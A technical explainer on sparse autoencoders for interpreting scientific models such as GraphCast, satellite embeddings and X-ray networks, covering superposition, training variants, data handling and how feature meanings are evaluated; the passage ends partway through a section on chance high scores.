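# Sparse autoencoders for extracting interpretable features from scientific and geophysical models

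## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why apply one to a scientific model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of another, usually much larger, neural network. It converts those numbers into a very long list in which only a few entries are active. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope each feature stands for one thing a person would recognise, such as a tropical cyclone or the part of a protein that binds a metal. The method became prominent in 2023 and 2024 as a way to study language models, the networks behind chatbots. Researchers have since applied it to networks that forecast weather, simulate fluids, encode satellite images and model proteins.

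These scientific networks predict well, but nobody quite knows how. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, was trained on 40 years of past weather. Its forecasts match and sometimes beat those of traditional physics-based simulations, using a fraction of the computing power. A traditional simulation applies equations that a meteorologist can read to quantities with names and units. GraphCast's inputs and outputs are also named quantities, but the values it computes in between are unlabelled numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, point out that this leaves open whether such a model encodes the laws of physics at all, and whether it will forecast reliably on weather unlike its training data. Some researchers argue that AI weather models already fail on extremes outside their training data.

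### Concepts as directions

The host model is the network under study. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every unit it processes, such as a point on the globe, a patch of an image or a residue (one link in a protein chain). This list is called an activation vector, and each number in it is the output of one neuron. An activation vector with 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space and behaves much like a point on a map.

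The obvious way to find out what the numbers mean is to go neuron by neuron and look for one that rises whenever, say, a hurricane is present. This works now and then. Some neurons in image-recognition networks do respond to one thing, such as a curve that faces left. In large language models such clean neurons seem to be rare, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many neurons there are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. (A monosemantic neuron or feature responds to just one.)

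The alternative is to look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations, and that the more of the concept there is, the further the activation vector extends along that direction. An activation vector x is then roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of concept 1 and z₁ is its strength on this input. One hint that concepts correspond to directions came from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

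*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has such a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version has decent support because simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in a network's activations, and pushing activations along a single direction can change what the network does. But some representations spread over several interacting dimensions, and the survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in light of these and other well-documented counterexamples. An SAE has the same limitation because it reconstructs activations using only straight directions.

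If concepts are directions, a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This would explain polysemantic neurons, since many concepts would contribute to each neuron's activation.

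### Three colours in two neurons

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two neurons, A and B, store the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Red, green and blue each have a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2).

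To read a colour back, we take the dot product of the activation vector with each direction (multiplying the matching entries and adding them up). We then apply ReLU, a standard neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For pure green, the dot product with green's own direction is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. With blue's direction it is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, and with red's it is also −1/2. ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so only green remains.

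| Colour stored | Neuron A | Neuron B | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither neuron identifies a colour on its own. Neuron A outputs −0.5 for both green and blue, and 0.5 for both half-strength red and a full-strength mix of red and green. Neuron B outputs 0.87 for green with or without red, and 0 for red, white and black. The three dot products followed by ReLU recover each colour exactly when it appears alone.

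The method starts to fail in the last two rows. With two colours present, it still picks out the right ones, but at half their true strength. With all three present at full strength, they cancel, and white becomes indistinguishable from black. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning only a few concepts are present at a time. If at most two of the three colours are present, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture. Without that restriction, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point.

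Networks can learn arrangements like this in training. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five inputs into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were almost always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each input was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The ReLU makes this possible because it sets negative values to zero, so when only one input is present, any negative overlap with the others adds no error to the output.

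Directions can overlap less in a real layer than in the toy example. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). This minimum is 1/2 for three colours in two neurons, but only about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, which are sizes that MacMillan and Ouellette used for GraphCast. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, if the directions are well spread, dot products and a ReLU can recover which concepts are present even when there are on the order of d/log n of them at once, provided the combination is random. In the worst case, the limit is closer to √d.

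None of this shows that large networks use superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their toy-network results would generalise to real networks. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable features is therefore weak evidence about how the host model stores information.

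### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

In the colour example the three directions are known. In a weather model nobody knows them, or how many there are. An SAE has to learn the directions, and a way of reading strengths along them, from a large pile of activation vectors with no labels attached. It has two parts. For an activation vector x with d entries and a list of M features:

Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

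Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

E is a matrix with M rows, one for each feature, and the encoder takes the dot product of x with every row. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The encoder's output z holds M strengths, most of them zero. D is a matrix with M columns, and column j is the direction of feature j. The decoder multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original vector. The full set of columns is called the dictionary. The colour example is an SAE with d = 2 and M = 3, in which E is the transpose of D and both offsets are zero.

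Ordinary autoencoders compress data by passing it through a narrow middle layer. An SAE's middle layer is wider than its input, often several times wider, but training keeps most of that layer's values at zero for any given input. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a dataset may span a great many concepts while any single item contains only a few. Older dictionary-learning methods searched for the best z separately for each input. The SAE's encoder computes z in one step, which matters when the training set holds billions of vectors.

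Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small. The classic loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. Ideally, the penalty would use the number of active features, called L0, but that count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

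The L1 penalty is an imperfect proxy for sparsity. Halving every strength in z and doubling the length of every column of the decoder D halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making z any sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing every decoder column at length one. The penalty also causes shrinkage, in which the SAE learns to produce strengths that are too low, even when a feature is plainly present, because the penalty grows with strength.

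### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided both problems by dropping the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets all others to zero, so the loss is reconstruction error alone. The researcher chooses k directly instead of tuning λ to get the right sparsity. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150 for language models.

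A fixed k gives air over a calm ocean as many active features as the eyewall of a hurricane. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a method that sets the budget for a whole batch of inputs instead. With B inputs in the batch, it keeps the B × k largest strengths. On a small language model, some inputs then used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so that one input's features do not depend on the other inputs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK to a network that generates molecules, with 1,024 features for 256-number activation vectors and k = 64.

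Larger dictionaries can cause different problems, called feature splitting and feature absorption. Both arise because sparsity favors using one specific feature over a general feature plus a detail. In feature splitting, a feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature for female words and names that stops responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary has a feature for Lily. These problems are not limited to language. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that their larger GraphCast dictionaries split tropical cyclones by region.

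The Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the nested Russian dolls, counters this by asking for several reconstructions at once:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

The sum runs over a series of increasing sizes m, and x̂ₘ uses only the first m features. The early features have to reconstruct the input passably on their own, which pushes them towards general concepts, while the later ones can be more specific. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. The method doesn't eliminate the problem, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes further training to remove the remaining redundancy.

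### Dead features, and what sparsity costs

In every variant, part of the dictionary can go unused. A dead feature is one that never, or almost never, becomes active. Training only adjusts features that take part in a reconstruction, so a dead feature tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no precautions. To prevent this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead. MacMillan and Ouellette used the same extra loss, with the same settings, for GraphCast, but dead features remained in some of their sparsest SAEs.

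The more basic drawback is lower accuracy, because using fewer active features simplifies the description but worsens the reconstruction. On GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette varied the number of active features, k, from 16 to 256 and found that the reconstruction error fell roughly as a power law in k. Researchers often report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared deviation of the activations from their mean.

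Even when this fraction is high, replacing activations with their reconstructions can make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with their largest SAE's reconstruction, the language model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. A low error also doesn't prove that the dictionary is good. With an unlimited number of features and k = 1, an SAE could give every activation vector its own dictionary entry and reconstruct them all perfectly, but the features would mean nothing. The loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so people have to check afterwards whether the features mean anything.

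### From photographs to proteins and weather

The idea of sparse representation predates the networks it is now applied to. By the 1960s, neuroscientists had proposed that the brain represents the world with few cells active at a time. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild each natural image from a few elements, and the elements they found resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Signal-processing researchers developed the mathematics of such dictionaries around the same time.

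In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, trained SAEs on small language models and reported features with specific meanings, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to one of its commercial models, and OpenAI (Gao et al.) scaled it up to GPT-4. Anthropic's SAE had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic amplified it, the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge in its answers.

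In large comparisons in 2025, SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting a given concept and at steering a model towards one, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give them lower priority. At about the same time, scientists were starting to use the method. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) lists applications to protein models, gene activity in single cells, weather and climate models, and networks that stand in for physics simulations, and adds an application to satellite data. It also repeats a warning from research on language models that SAEs with random, untrained dictionaries come close to trained ones on common measures of interpretability.

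### What scientists hope to gain

One hope is that sparse autoencoders can help check whether a model has learned physics. A feature that becomes active around hurricanes might represent a hurricane as a physical system, with its low pressure and rotating winds tied together. MacMillan and Ouellette note that it might instead be little more than a threshold on how fast the air is spinning at certain latitudes. The two kinds of feature would look much alike on a map, but changing them could affect the forecast differently.

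Another reason to use one is to catch and correct errors. MacMillan and Ouellette found grid-locked features in GraphCast, which follow fixed points of the model's computational mesh and often have nothing to do with the weather. It is not known whether these features harm the forecasts, but a modeller who can see them can try a different mesh. Benson and colleagues describe a different failure. If one number in a satellite embedding encodes deciduous forest in Europe and irrigated cropland elsewhere, a forest map trained in Europe will mislabel irrigated cropland elsewhere as forest, without any warning. Separate features for forest and cropland would make this change in meaning visible.

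The most ambitious hope is to learn something new about nature. A network that forecasts weather in a fraction of the usual computing time must have found some compact description of the atmosphere, and MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that its features could lead to physical pathways nobody has described. Peng and colleagues argue that the real advantage of SAEs is in finding unknown concepts, since an SAE lists concepts that no one thought to ask for. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher could not have specified the concept in advance, but it may already be familiar. A discovery in physics or biology has to be new to the field. It may also be hard to recognise. Elhage and colleagues remark that if AlphaFold, the protein-structure network, relies on some important chemical structure, people may well not understand it at first. A feature representing that structure would initially look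 much like a meaningless one.

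## What has to change when the model reads grids or molecules instead of words?

An SAE can work on any list of activation vectors. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector per token at every layer, so the list is largely ready-made. For a model of the atmosphere, which has no words, the researcher has to choose what each vector should describe, which layer to take it from, which of several billion near-duplicate vectors to keep, and how many features to look for.

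### What takes the place of a word

Sparse autoencoders adapt easily to protein language models, which compute a vector for each amino acid, much as a chatbot does for each token. By contrast, a network that sorts particle collisions may have a single vector for a whole detector event, in which case a feature describes the entire collision.

For maps, the area each input vector covers depends on how the host model divides up space. *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* (2026) takes one vector for every point on a weather model's grid and flattens the map into a list that doesn't record which points were neighbours. SONNY, a small weather model, has one vector for every four grid points. For satellite images, Benson and colleagues used one vector per 10-metre pixel, but the vectors in their two datasets contain different information. Tessera computes each pixel's vector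 from that pixel's own history, while AlphaEarth also uses the surrounding area, so a feature that is active on an AlphaEarth pixel may reflect something nearby.

Researchers often centre or rescale the vectors before training, which can remove information. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026), a study of the fluid model Walrus, centres the vectors and scales them to the same length. If Walrus represents the strength of a flow by the length of the vector, the SAE will miss it. *Target Concept Tuning* subtracts the average over all grid points in a weather state, which removes anything common to the whole globe at that moment.

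### GraphCast's mesh

For example, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. Repeating this step 40 times, feeding each prediction back in, gives a ten-day forecast. The model was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that combines past observations with a physical model to reconstruct global weather.

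GraphCast takes two weather states as input. Each state covers a latitude-longitude grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Every point has 227 weather variables, with five at the surface and six, such as temperature and humidity, at each of 37 pressure levels. Together with data on sunlight, time, terrain and location, the two states give GraphCast 474 input numbers per point. It handles them in three stages, called encode, process and decode.

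The encoder moves the information from the grid onto a coarser mesh. To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. They split each triangle into four, pushed the new corners out onto the sphere, and did this six times. After r rounds there are 10 × 4ʳ + 2 corners, or nodes, so the final mesh has 40,962. Neighboring nodes are roughly 120 km apart, and there is one node for every 25 or so grid points. The mesh also keeps the edges from every earlier round, including the original ones, which are about 7,000 km long, so information can cross the globe in a few steps.

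The processor has 16 layers, and each node has 512 numbers. In each layer, a small network computes a message for every edge, using the edge's own vector and those of the two nodes it joins. Each node then adds up its incoming messages, and another small network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) computes an update:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + MLP(vᵢ, sum of messages to node i)

The update adds to the node's vector instead of replacing it, which makes the vector the closest thing GraphCast has to a token's vector in a language model. MacMillan and Ouellette chose to study this vector. It describes a whole column of air, so a feature has a position on the map but no particular height. In the last stage, the decoder uses the three nodes around each grid point to compute the change in weather there, then adds that change to the current state.

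### 2.39 billion vectors

To collect training data, MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for a single step from each six-hourly state in 40 years of ERA5 and saved the node vectors. The total is:

40 years × 365.25 days × 4 states × 40,962 nodes ≈ 2.39 billion vectors per layer

At 512 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, one layer takes up 4.9 terabytes, and all 16 would take 78.

The most closely examined SAE reads layer 8 of GraphCast. It has 4,096 features, with 32 active at each node, and about 4.2 million weights, compared with GraphCast's 36.7 million. On average, each feature is active at 320 nodes at a time, or just under 1% of the globe. Storing only the strengths and indices of the 32 active features at each node takes about half a terabyte for the whole layer, much less than storing the SAE's input.

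This set-up leaves out the edges, which have 512 numbers each and also carry information from layer to layer. There are 327,660 edges, eight times the number of nodes, so saving them would take another 39 terabytes per layer. The SAE may therefore miss concepts that the model represents on the edges.

The nodes also differ in how they are connected, but the set-up treats them as equivalent. A node from the last round of splitting has six incoming edges, all of them short. One of the original 12 has 35, because it started with five and gained five more in each round. MacMillan and Ouellette link this unevenness to the grid-locked features in their dictionary.

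### Which layer to read

Benson and colleagues had little choice of layer for satellite embeddings because they worked with the published output of each model. GraphCast offers a choice of 16 layers, and MacMillan and Ouellette picked layer 8 because it is in the middle.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained SAEs on all 16 layers and picked the feature in each layer whose active nodes best overlapped the current positions of tropical cyclones. They then compared the same activity with the cyclones' positions six hours later. Only from layer 8 on did the features match the later positions better than the current ones, even though they had been chosen for matching the current ones. Their match with the shape of the storm's pressure field shifted in the same way from layer 9.

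This fits GraphCast's task, which is to predict the state six hours ahead from the present state. It also means that a feature's label should depend on its layer. A feature in layer 3 may mean "there is a cyclone here", while one in layer 14 may mean "there will be a cyclone here in six hours". The switch from present to future happens around layer 8. Each layer has its own SAE, though, so the SAEs don't show how information moves from one layer to the next.

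### When neighbours are nearly identical

The air over one node is usually much like the air 120 km away, or in the same place six hours later, so the 2.39 billion vectors contain far fewer independent examples. Even so, MacMillan and Ouellette needed at least 20 years of data, or about 1.2 billion vectors, before the SAE's error levelled off.

One reason to keep so many vectors is that the weather of interest is rare. In their labelled data, only about one node in 10,000 was inside a tropical cyclone. At that rate, the 40 years of data contain at most about 240,000 cyclone vectors. The SAE for SONNY used 3.6 million vectors from 500 days. A random sample of that size from the GraphCast data would contain about 360 cyclone vectors, far fewer than one per storm, since Liu and colleagues count 205 cyclones in 2018 and 2019 alone.

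GraphCast's mesh nodes are spread almost evenly over the globe, but points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles. Half of the Earth's surface is within 30 degrees of the equator, yet only a third of the grid points are. If an SAE gives every grid point equal weight, too much of its dictionary will therefore represent polar air. When Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast, they corrected for this crowding by weighting errors by area, but the loss for the SONNY SAE has no such weights.

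Similar neighbours also make it harder to test an SAE on data it has not seen. If one pixel of a wheat field is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test is too easy. Benson and colleagues sampled 210,000 patches of land, each 640 metres across and at least 4 km apart, and assigned each whole patch to either the training or the test set. They measured reconstruction on only two pixels from each test patch.

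They also measured how quickly features change with distance. For pixels s and s′ that are h metres apart, the semivariance of a feature with strength z is

γ(h) = ½ × average of (z(s) − z(s′))²

A feature's semivariance at a given distance is half the average squared difference between its values at pixels that far apart. Divided by the feature's overall variance, it is near 0 when pixels at that distance are alike and near 1 when they are unrelated. The correlation length is the distance at which this ratio reaches 0.63, where the correlation between pixels has fallen to 0.37. The sample combines 400 randomly chosen patches with some of each one's near and more distant neighbours, so that it covers short and long distances fairly.

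The correlation length was between 20 and 33 km for the typical SAE feature and 1,240 km for the typical raw number in an AlphaEarth vector. This suggests that a gap of 4 km is too small to make the test patches independent. With 100,000 training patches spread over the world's land, a typical test patch has a training patch about 18 km away. The split prevents the SAE from being tested on a field it has already seen, but it doesn't measure how well the SAE would do on an unfamiliar region. Comparisons between methods are safer, since they all benefit from the same overlap.

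### How many features

| Host model | One vector describes | Numbers per vector | Features | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Mesh node | 512 | 4,096 | 32 |
| SONNY | Four grid points | 384 | 1,024 | Not fixed |
| AlphaEarth | 10 m pixel | 64 | 1,024 | 16 on average |
| Tessera | 10 m pixel | 128 | 1,024 | 16 on average |

The SAE for Walrus is larger, with 22,528 features, but this is eight times the size of the layer, the same ratio as for GraphCast.

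Reconstruction error is little help in choosing a dictionary size. When Benson and colleagues went from 512 features to 2,048, with 16 active, the fraction of variance explained changed by less than 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette tried dictionaries from 2,048 to 16,384 features, and in their sparser SAEs the size made no measurable difference to the error. They note that dead features may be part of the reason, since a large dictionary doesn't help if much of it is unused. Larger dictionaries also needed more data before 90% of their features were in use.

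Measuring how well single features matched known weather was more informative, but the results depended on the type of weather. Dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features did best for tropical cyclones, while no size stood out for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. A dictionary size chosen because it gives the best cyclone feature may therefore be wrong for other kinds of weather.

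### Does a linear code suit the atmosphere?

Cheon (2026) argues in *Beyond Linear Superposition* that a standard SAE is a poor fit for weather models because it rebuilds each vector as a linear combination of directions, while many atmospheric processes have thresholds and limits. For example, a blocking high, the kind of stalled high-pressure system behind many heatwaves, differs from an ordinary high in more than its pressure.

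This argument has a gap, because the SAE has to describe only the host model's activations, not the atmosphere. By a middle layer, the host model has applied many nonlinear steps to its input and may already represent "blocking high" as a linear direction. A standard SAE is also partly nonlinear. Each feature has its own learned offset, so ReLU can keep it at zero until the signal passes a threshold specific to that feature. Above that threshold, the feature's activation can only rise linearly with the signal.

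Cheon's alternative, KAN-SAE, gives each feature a learned curve in place of ReLU. The idea comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions. The encoder becomes

zⱼ = φⱼ([E(x − b) + c]ⱼ), where φⱼ(t) = Σ aⱼₖBₖ(t)

Here φⱼ is a spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces. The Bₖ are nine fixed bump-shaped functions spread along the input range, and the SAE learns their nine heights aⱼₖ for each feature. The curve can rise slowly and then steeply, flatten out, or go back down. The decoder is the same as before, x̂ = Dz + b, so despite the paper's title, KAN-SAE still represents an activation vector as a sum of straight directions and changes only how it computes their strengths.

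Cheon trained KAN-SAE and a baseline on the last layer of SONNY, both with an L1 penalty. The baseline differed only in using ReLU.

| | KAN-SAE | ReLU baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Features alive | 95.2% | 55.5% |
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Average sum of strengths (L1) | 111.4 | 147.4 |
| Pairs of features with a correlation above 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |

KAN-SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, but far more of its features were in use and they overlapped less. (The correlations are between each feature's average activity over Europe, so they are less informative about features that matter elsewhere.)

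In Cheon's study, one KAN-SAE feature was strongest on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record European heatwave, and peaked 2 degrees from the centre of the event. The closest match in the baseline SAE was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in September 2018, both SAEs had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm. Cheon concludes that a typhoon is distinct enough for a linear method to find, while a heatwave needs a nonlinear one.

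The evidence for this is weak, partly because "alive" means different things for the two SAEs. A baseline feature is alive if it ever becomes active. A KAN-SAE feature is alive if the largest of its nine heights has a magnitude of at least 1.4021, a cutoff that Cheon chose because it separated two clusters in the data. This test depends on the feature's weights and doesn't show how often the feature is active.

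KAN-SAE may also not be very sparse. Its typical feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, compared with one day for the baseline. This is not conclusive, because each day has 7,200 patches and a feature for thunderstorms, say, could be active somewhere on Earth every day. L0, the average number of features active on a patch, would settle the question, but Cheon reports only L1, which adds up the features' strengths. A lower L1 can come from many weak features as easily as from a few strong ones. There is reason to expect many weak ones, because of how KAN-SAE differs from a ReLU model. ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs, which is how features die. A spline rarely outputs exactly zero, which keeps KAN-SAE's features alive but may also keep them from switching off.

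Cheon's baseline was also weak. Nearly half of its features were dead, so it may have lacked a heatwave feature because it had too few features left, rather than because heatwaves are nonlinear. MacMillan and Ouellette had the same trouble when they first tried an L1 SAE on GraphCast, with a few features active on everything and much of the dictionary unused. Switching to TopK with the extra loss for dead features helped a great deal without any splines, but Cheon didn't test a TopK SAE.

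A further experiment supports the heatwave feature itself. Cheon added the feature's direction to SONNY's activations during the 2019 heatwave, which raised the forecast temperature over Europe by an average of up to 1.42 °C. But this bypasses the splines, because it adds the decoder's direction straight to the activations. The warming was also almost exactly proportional to the amount added, as one would expect if SONNY represented the heatwave linearly. Cheon also links the feature to two others in SONNY's first layer, with correlations of about 0.9 and −0.9. These are across 500 days from all seasons, so the seasonal cycle could explain them.

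Cheon acknowledges that the study covers one layer of one model and two kinds of event, and that the cutoff for "alive" needs better justification. A fairer test would compare KAN-SAE with a TopK SAE that has the same number of active features.

### Features that are maps

Another possible limitation is that an SAE gives each feature a single number per vector. If the vector describes a whole image, that number can show that a pattern is present but not where. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, replace the number with a map. The reconstruction becomes

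x̂ = Σ Dⱼ ∗ zⱼ

where zⱼ is now a map of strengths, Dⱼ is a small pattern, and ∗ is convolution, which stamps a copy of the pattern wherever the map is not zero. The method limits sparsity in two ways. It keeps only the k features whose maps are strongest overall, and within each map it keeps only a few locations.

One tested version of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) stores each pattern as a set of frequencies, an idea taken from Fourier neural operators, which are networks used to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. Frequencies don't depend on how finely the image is sampled, so the same SAE can work at several resolutions.

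Tolooshams and colleagues trained their new SAE directly on images, not on the activations of a host model. When a handwritten digit moved across the frame, the new SAE used the same features at different locations, while a standard SAE kept switching features. After training on images of 28 × 28 pixels, the new SAE still reconstructed larger versions accurately, while the standard SAE's error rose sharply. The new SAE also needed about a tenth as many features to reach the same accuracy, though this somewhat overstates its advantage because each of its features is a whole map of numbers. It takes more memory and computing time than a standard SAE with the same number of features, and the researchers don't claim that it fixes feature splitting or absorption.

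Much of this advantage would disappear on a model like GraphCast, because the GraphCast SAE already applies the same dictionary at every node. A hurricane that moves from one node to the next can therefore keep its feature. A map could still add a single feature for a pattern that covers many nodes, such as a front or the spiral of a storm, and a dictionary that works on both coarse and fine versions of a weather model. Nobody has yet shown either benefit on a weather model's activations. The Fourier version would also need adapting, because it requires a regular grid and GraphCast's mesh wraps around a sphere.

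## How do specialists decide what a feature means?

Training an SAE produces thousands of unnamed features. Naming a language model's features takes little expertise, because anyone who can read can look at the passages where a feature is active and see what they share. *C²R* (2026), a study of language-model SAEs, recruited three annotators with high-school-level English to predict where features would be active. Each made 450 predictions, and a language model given the same task agreed with them 97.3% of the time.

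A GraphCast feature is a set of patches on a map of the world, and a protein feature is a set of positions along a chain. A specialist has to supply the concept and show that the feature fits it better than other concepts that occur in much the same places.

### Looking at the strongest examples

Researchers usually start with the inputs on which a feature is strongest, which can suggest a concept that no catalogue contains. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, relied on this method for SAE-Rad, a system that writes reports on chest X-rays. Their host model is Rad-DINO, an image network that turns each X-ray into a single vector of 768 numbers. The SAE has 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on a typical image. To label a feature, they took its ten strongest images and gave the radiologists' reports on them, but not the images themselves, to Claude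 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, and asked it to identify what the reports had in common.

In one example, Claude labeled a feature as an enlarged heart together with abnormalities of the aorta. At least seven of the ten reports described an enlarged heart, but only five of those also described an abnormal aorta, and two reports mentioned neither. Abdulaal and colleagues had encouraged this kind of label by telling Claude to find the one common feature, join several elements with "and", and avoid "or". Both conditions also become more common with age, so a feature for elderly patients could have produced the same ten reports.

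A label based on reports also misses whatever radiologists don't write down. Some SAE-Rad features respond to piercings or inverted X-rays, which a radiologist has little reason to mention. Ten images are also a small sample. With 239,931 training images and 14 active features on each, the average feature is active on nearly 70 images, and its meaning may be different on those where it is only weakly active.

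Even a consistent set of examples can mislead if two things always occur together. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. In its training data, every pneumothorax case has a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition. A feature for drains and a feature for collapsed lungs could therefore activate most strongly on the same images. To tell them apart, the study marks the patches of each X-ray where the feature is strongest and has an AI model judge whether the marked structure is evidence of disease.

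### Precision, recall and F1

Ten examples can't show how often a feature is wrong. For that, researchers compare its activity with a catalogue, a record of where and when experts found the thing in question. For a storm feature, precision is the share of its active nodes that lie inside a catalogued storm. Recall is the share of the catalogued storm nodes on which it is active. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

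F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a storm covers 20 of GraphCast's 40,962 mesh nodes, and a feature is active on 22 nodes, 10 of which are inside the storm.

| | Inside the storm | Outside the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 10 | 12 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 40,930 |

Precision is 10/22, or 0.45, and recall is 10/20, or 0.50, so F1 is about 0.48. Yet the feature classifies 40,940 of the 40,962 nodes correctly, an accuracy of 99.95%. A feature that was never active would have slightly higher accuracy, with 20 errors instead of 22, but its F1 would be zero.

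MacMillan and Ouellette fitted a logistic probe to each feature they found in GraphCast, to convert the feature's strength at a node into the probability that the node is inside a cyclone. The best cyclone feature had an F1 of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored only 0.01, so the feature is clearly related to cyclones.

The score doesn't show what kind of errors the feature makes. A feature would score about 0.48 if it traced half of all storms exactly and raised a similar number of false alarms, or if it found every storm but placed it roughly two nodes off centre. Some displacement is likely here, since Liu and colleagues found that at around this layer, GraphCast's cyclone features begin to match where the storm will be six hours later.

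A feature can also match a catalogue fairly well by tracking something simpler than the catalogued event. For atmospheric rivers, a single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, and MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because these rivers occur with high water vapour. A feature with a respectable score might therefore be detecting only moist air.

The opposite error occurs when an SAE splits one concept across several features. If five features each detected cyclones in a different ocean, all five would have low recall, even if together they missed no cyclones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) allows a group of features to match one human-annotated concept. On image models, this consistently worked better than pairing each concept with a single feature.

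### Choosing the best of thousands

MacMillan and Ouellette tested every feature in the dictionary and reported the one that scored highest. A search that large can produce high scores by chance. If 4,096 features were pure noise, about 205 would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level, and the best would have a correlation of about 0.5 with any quantity measured over 50 independent events.

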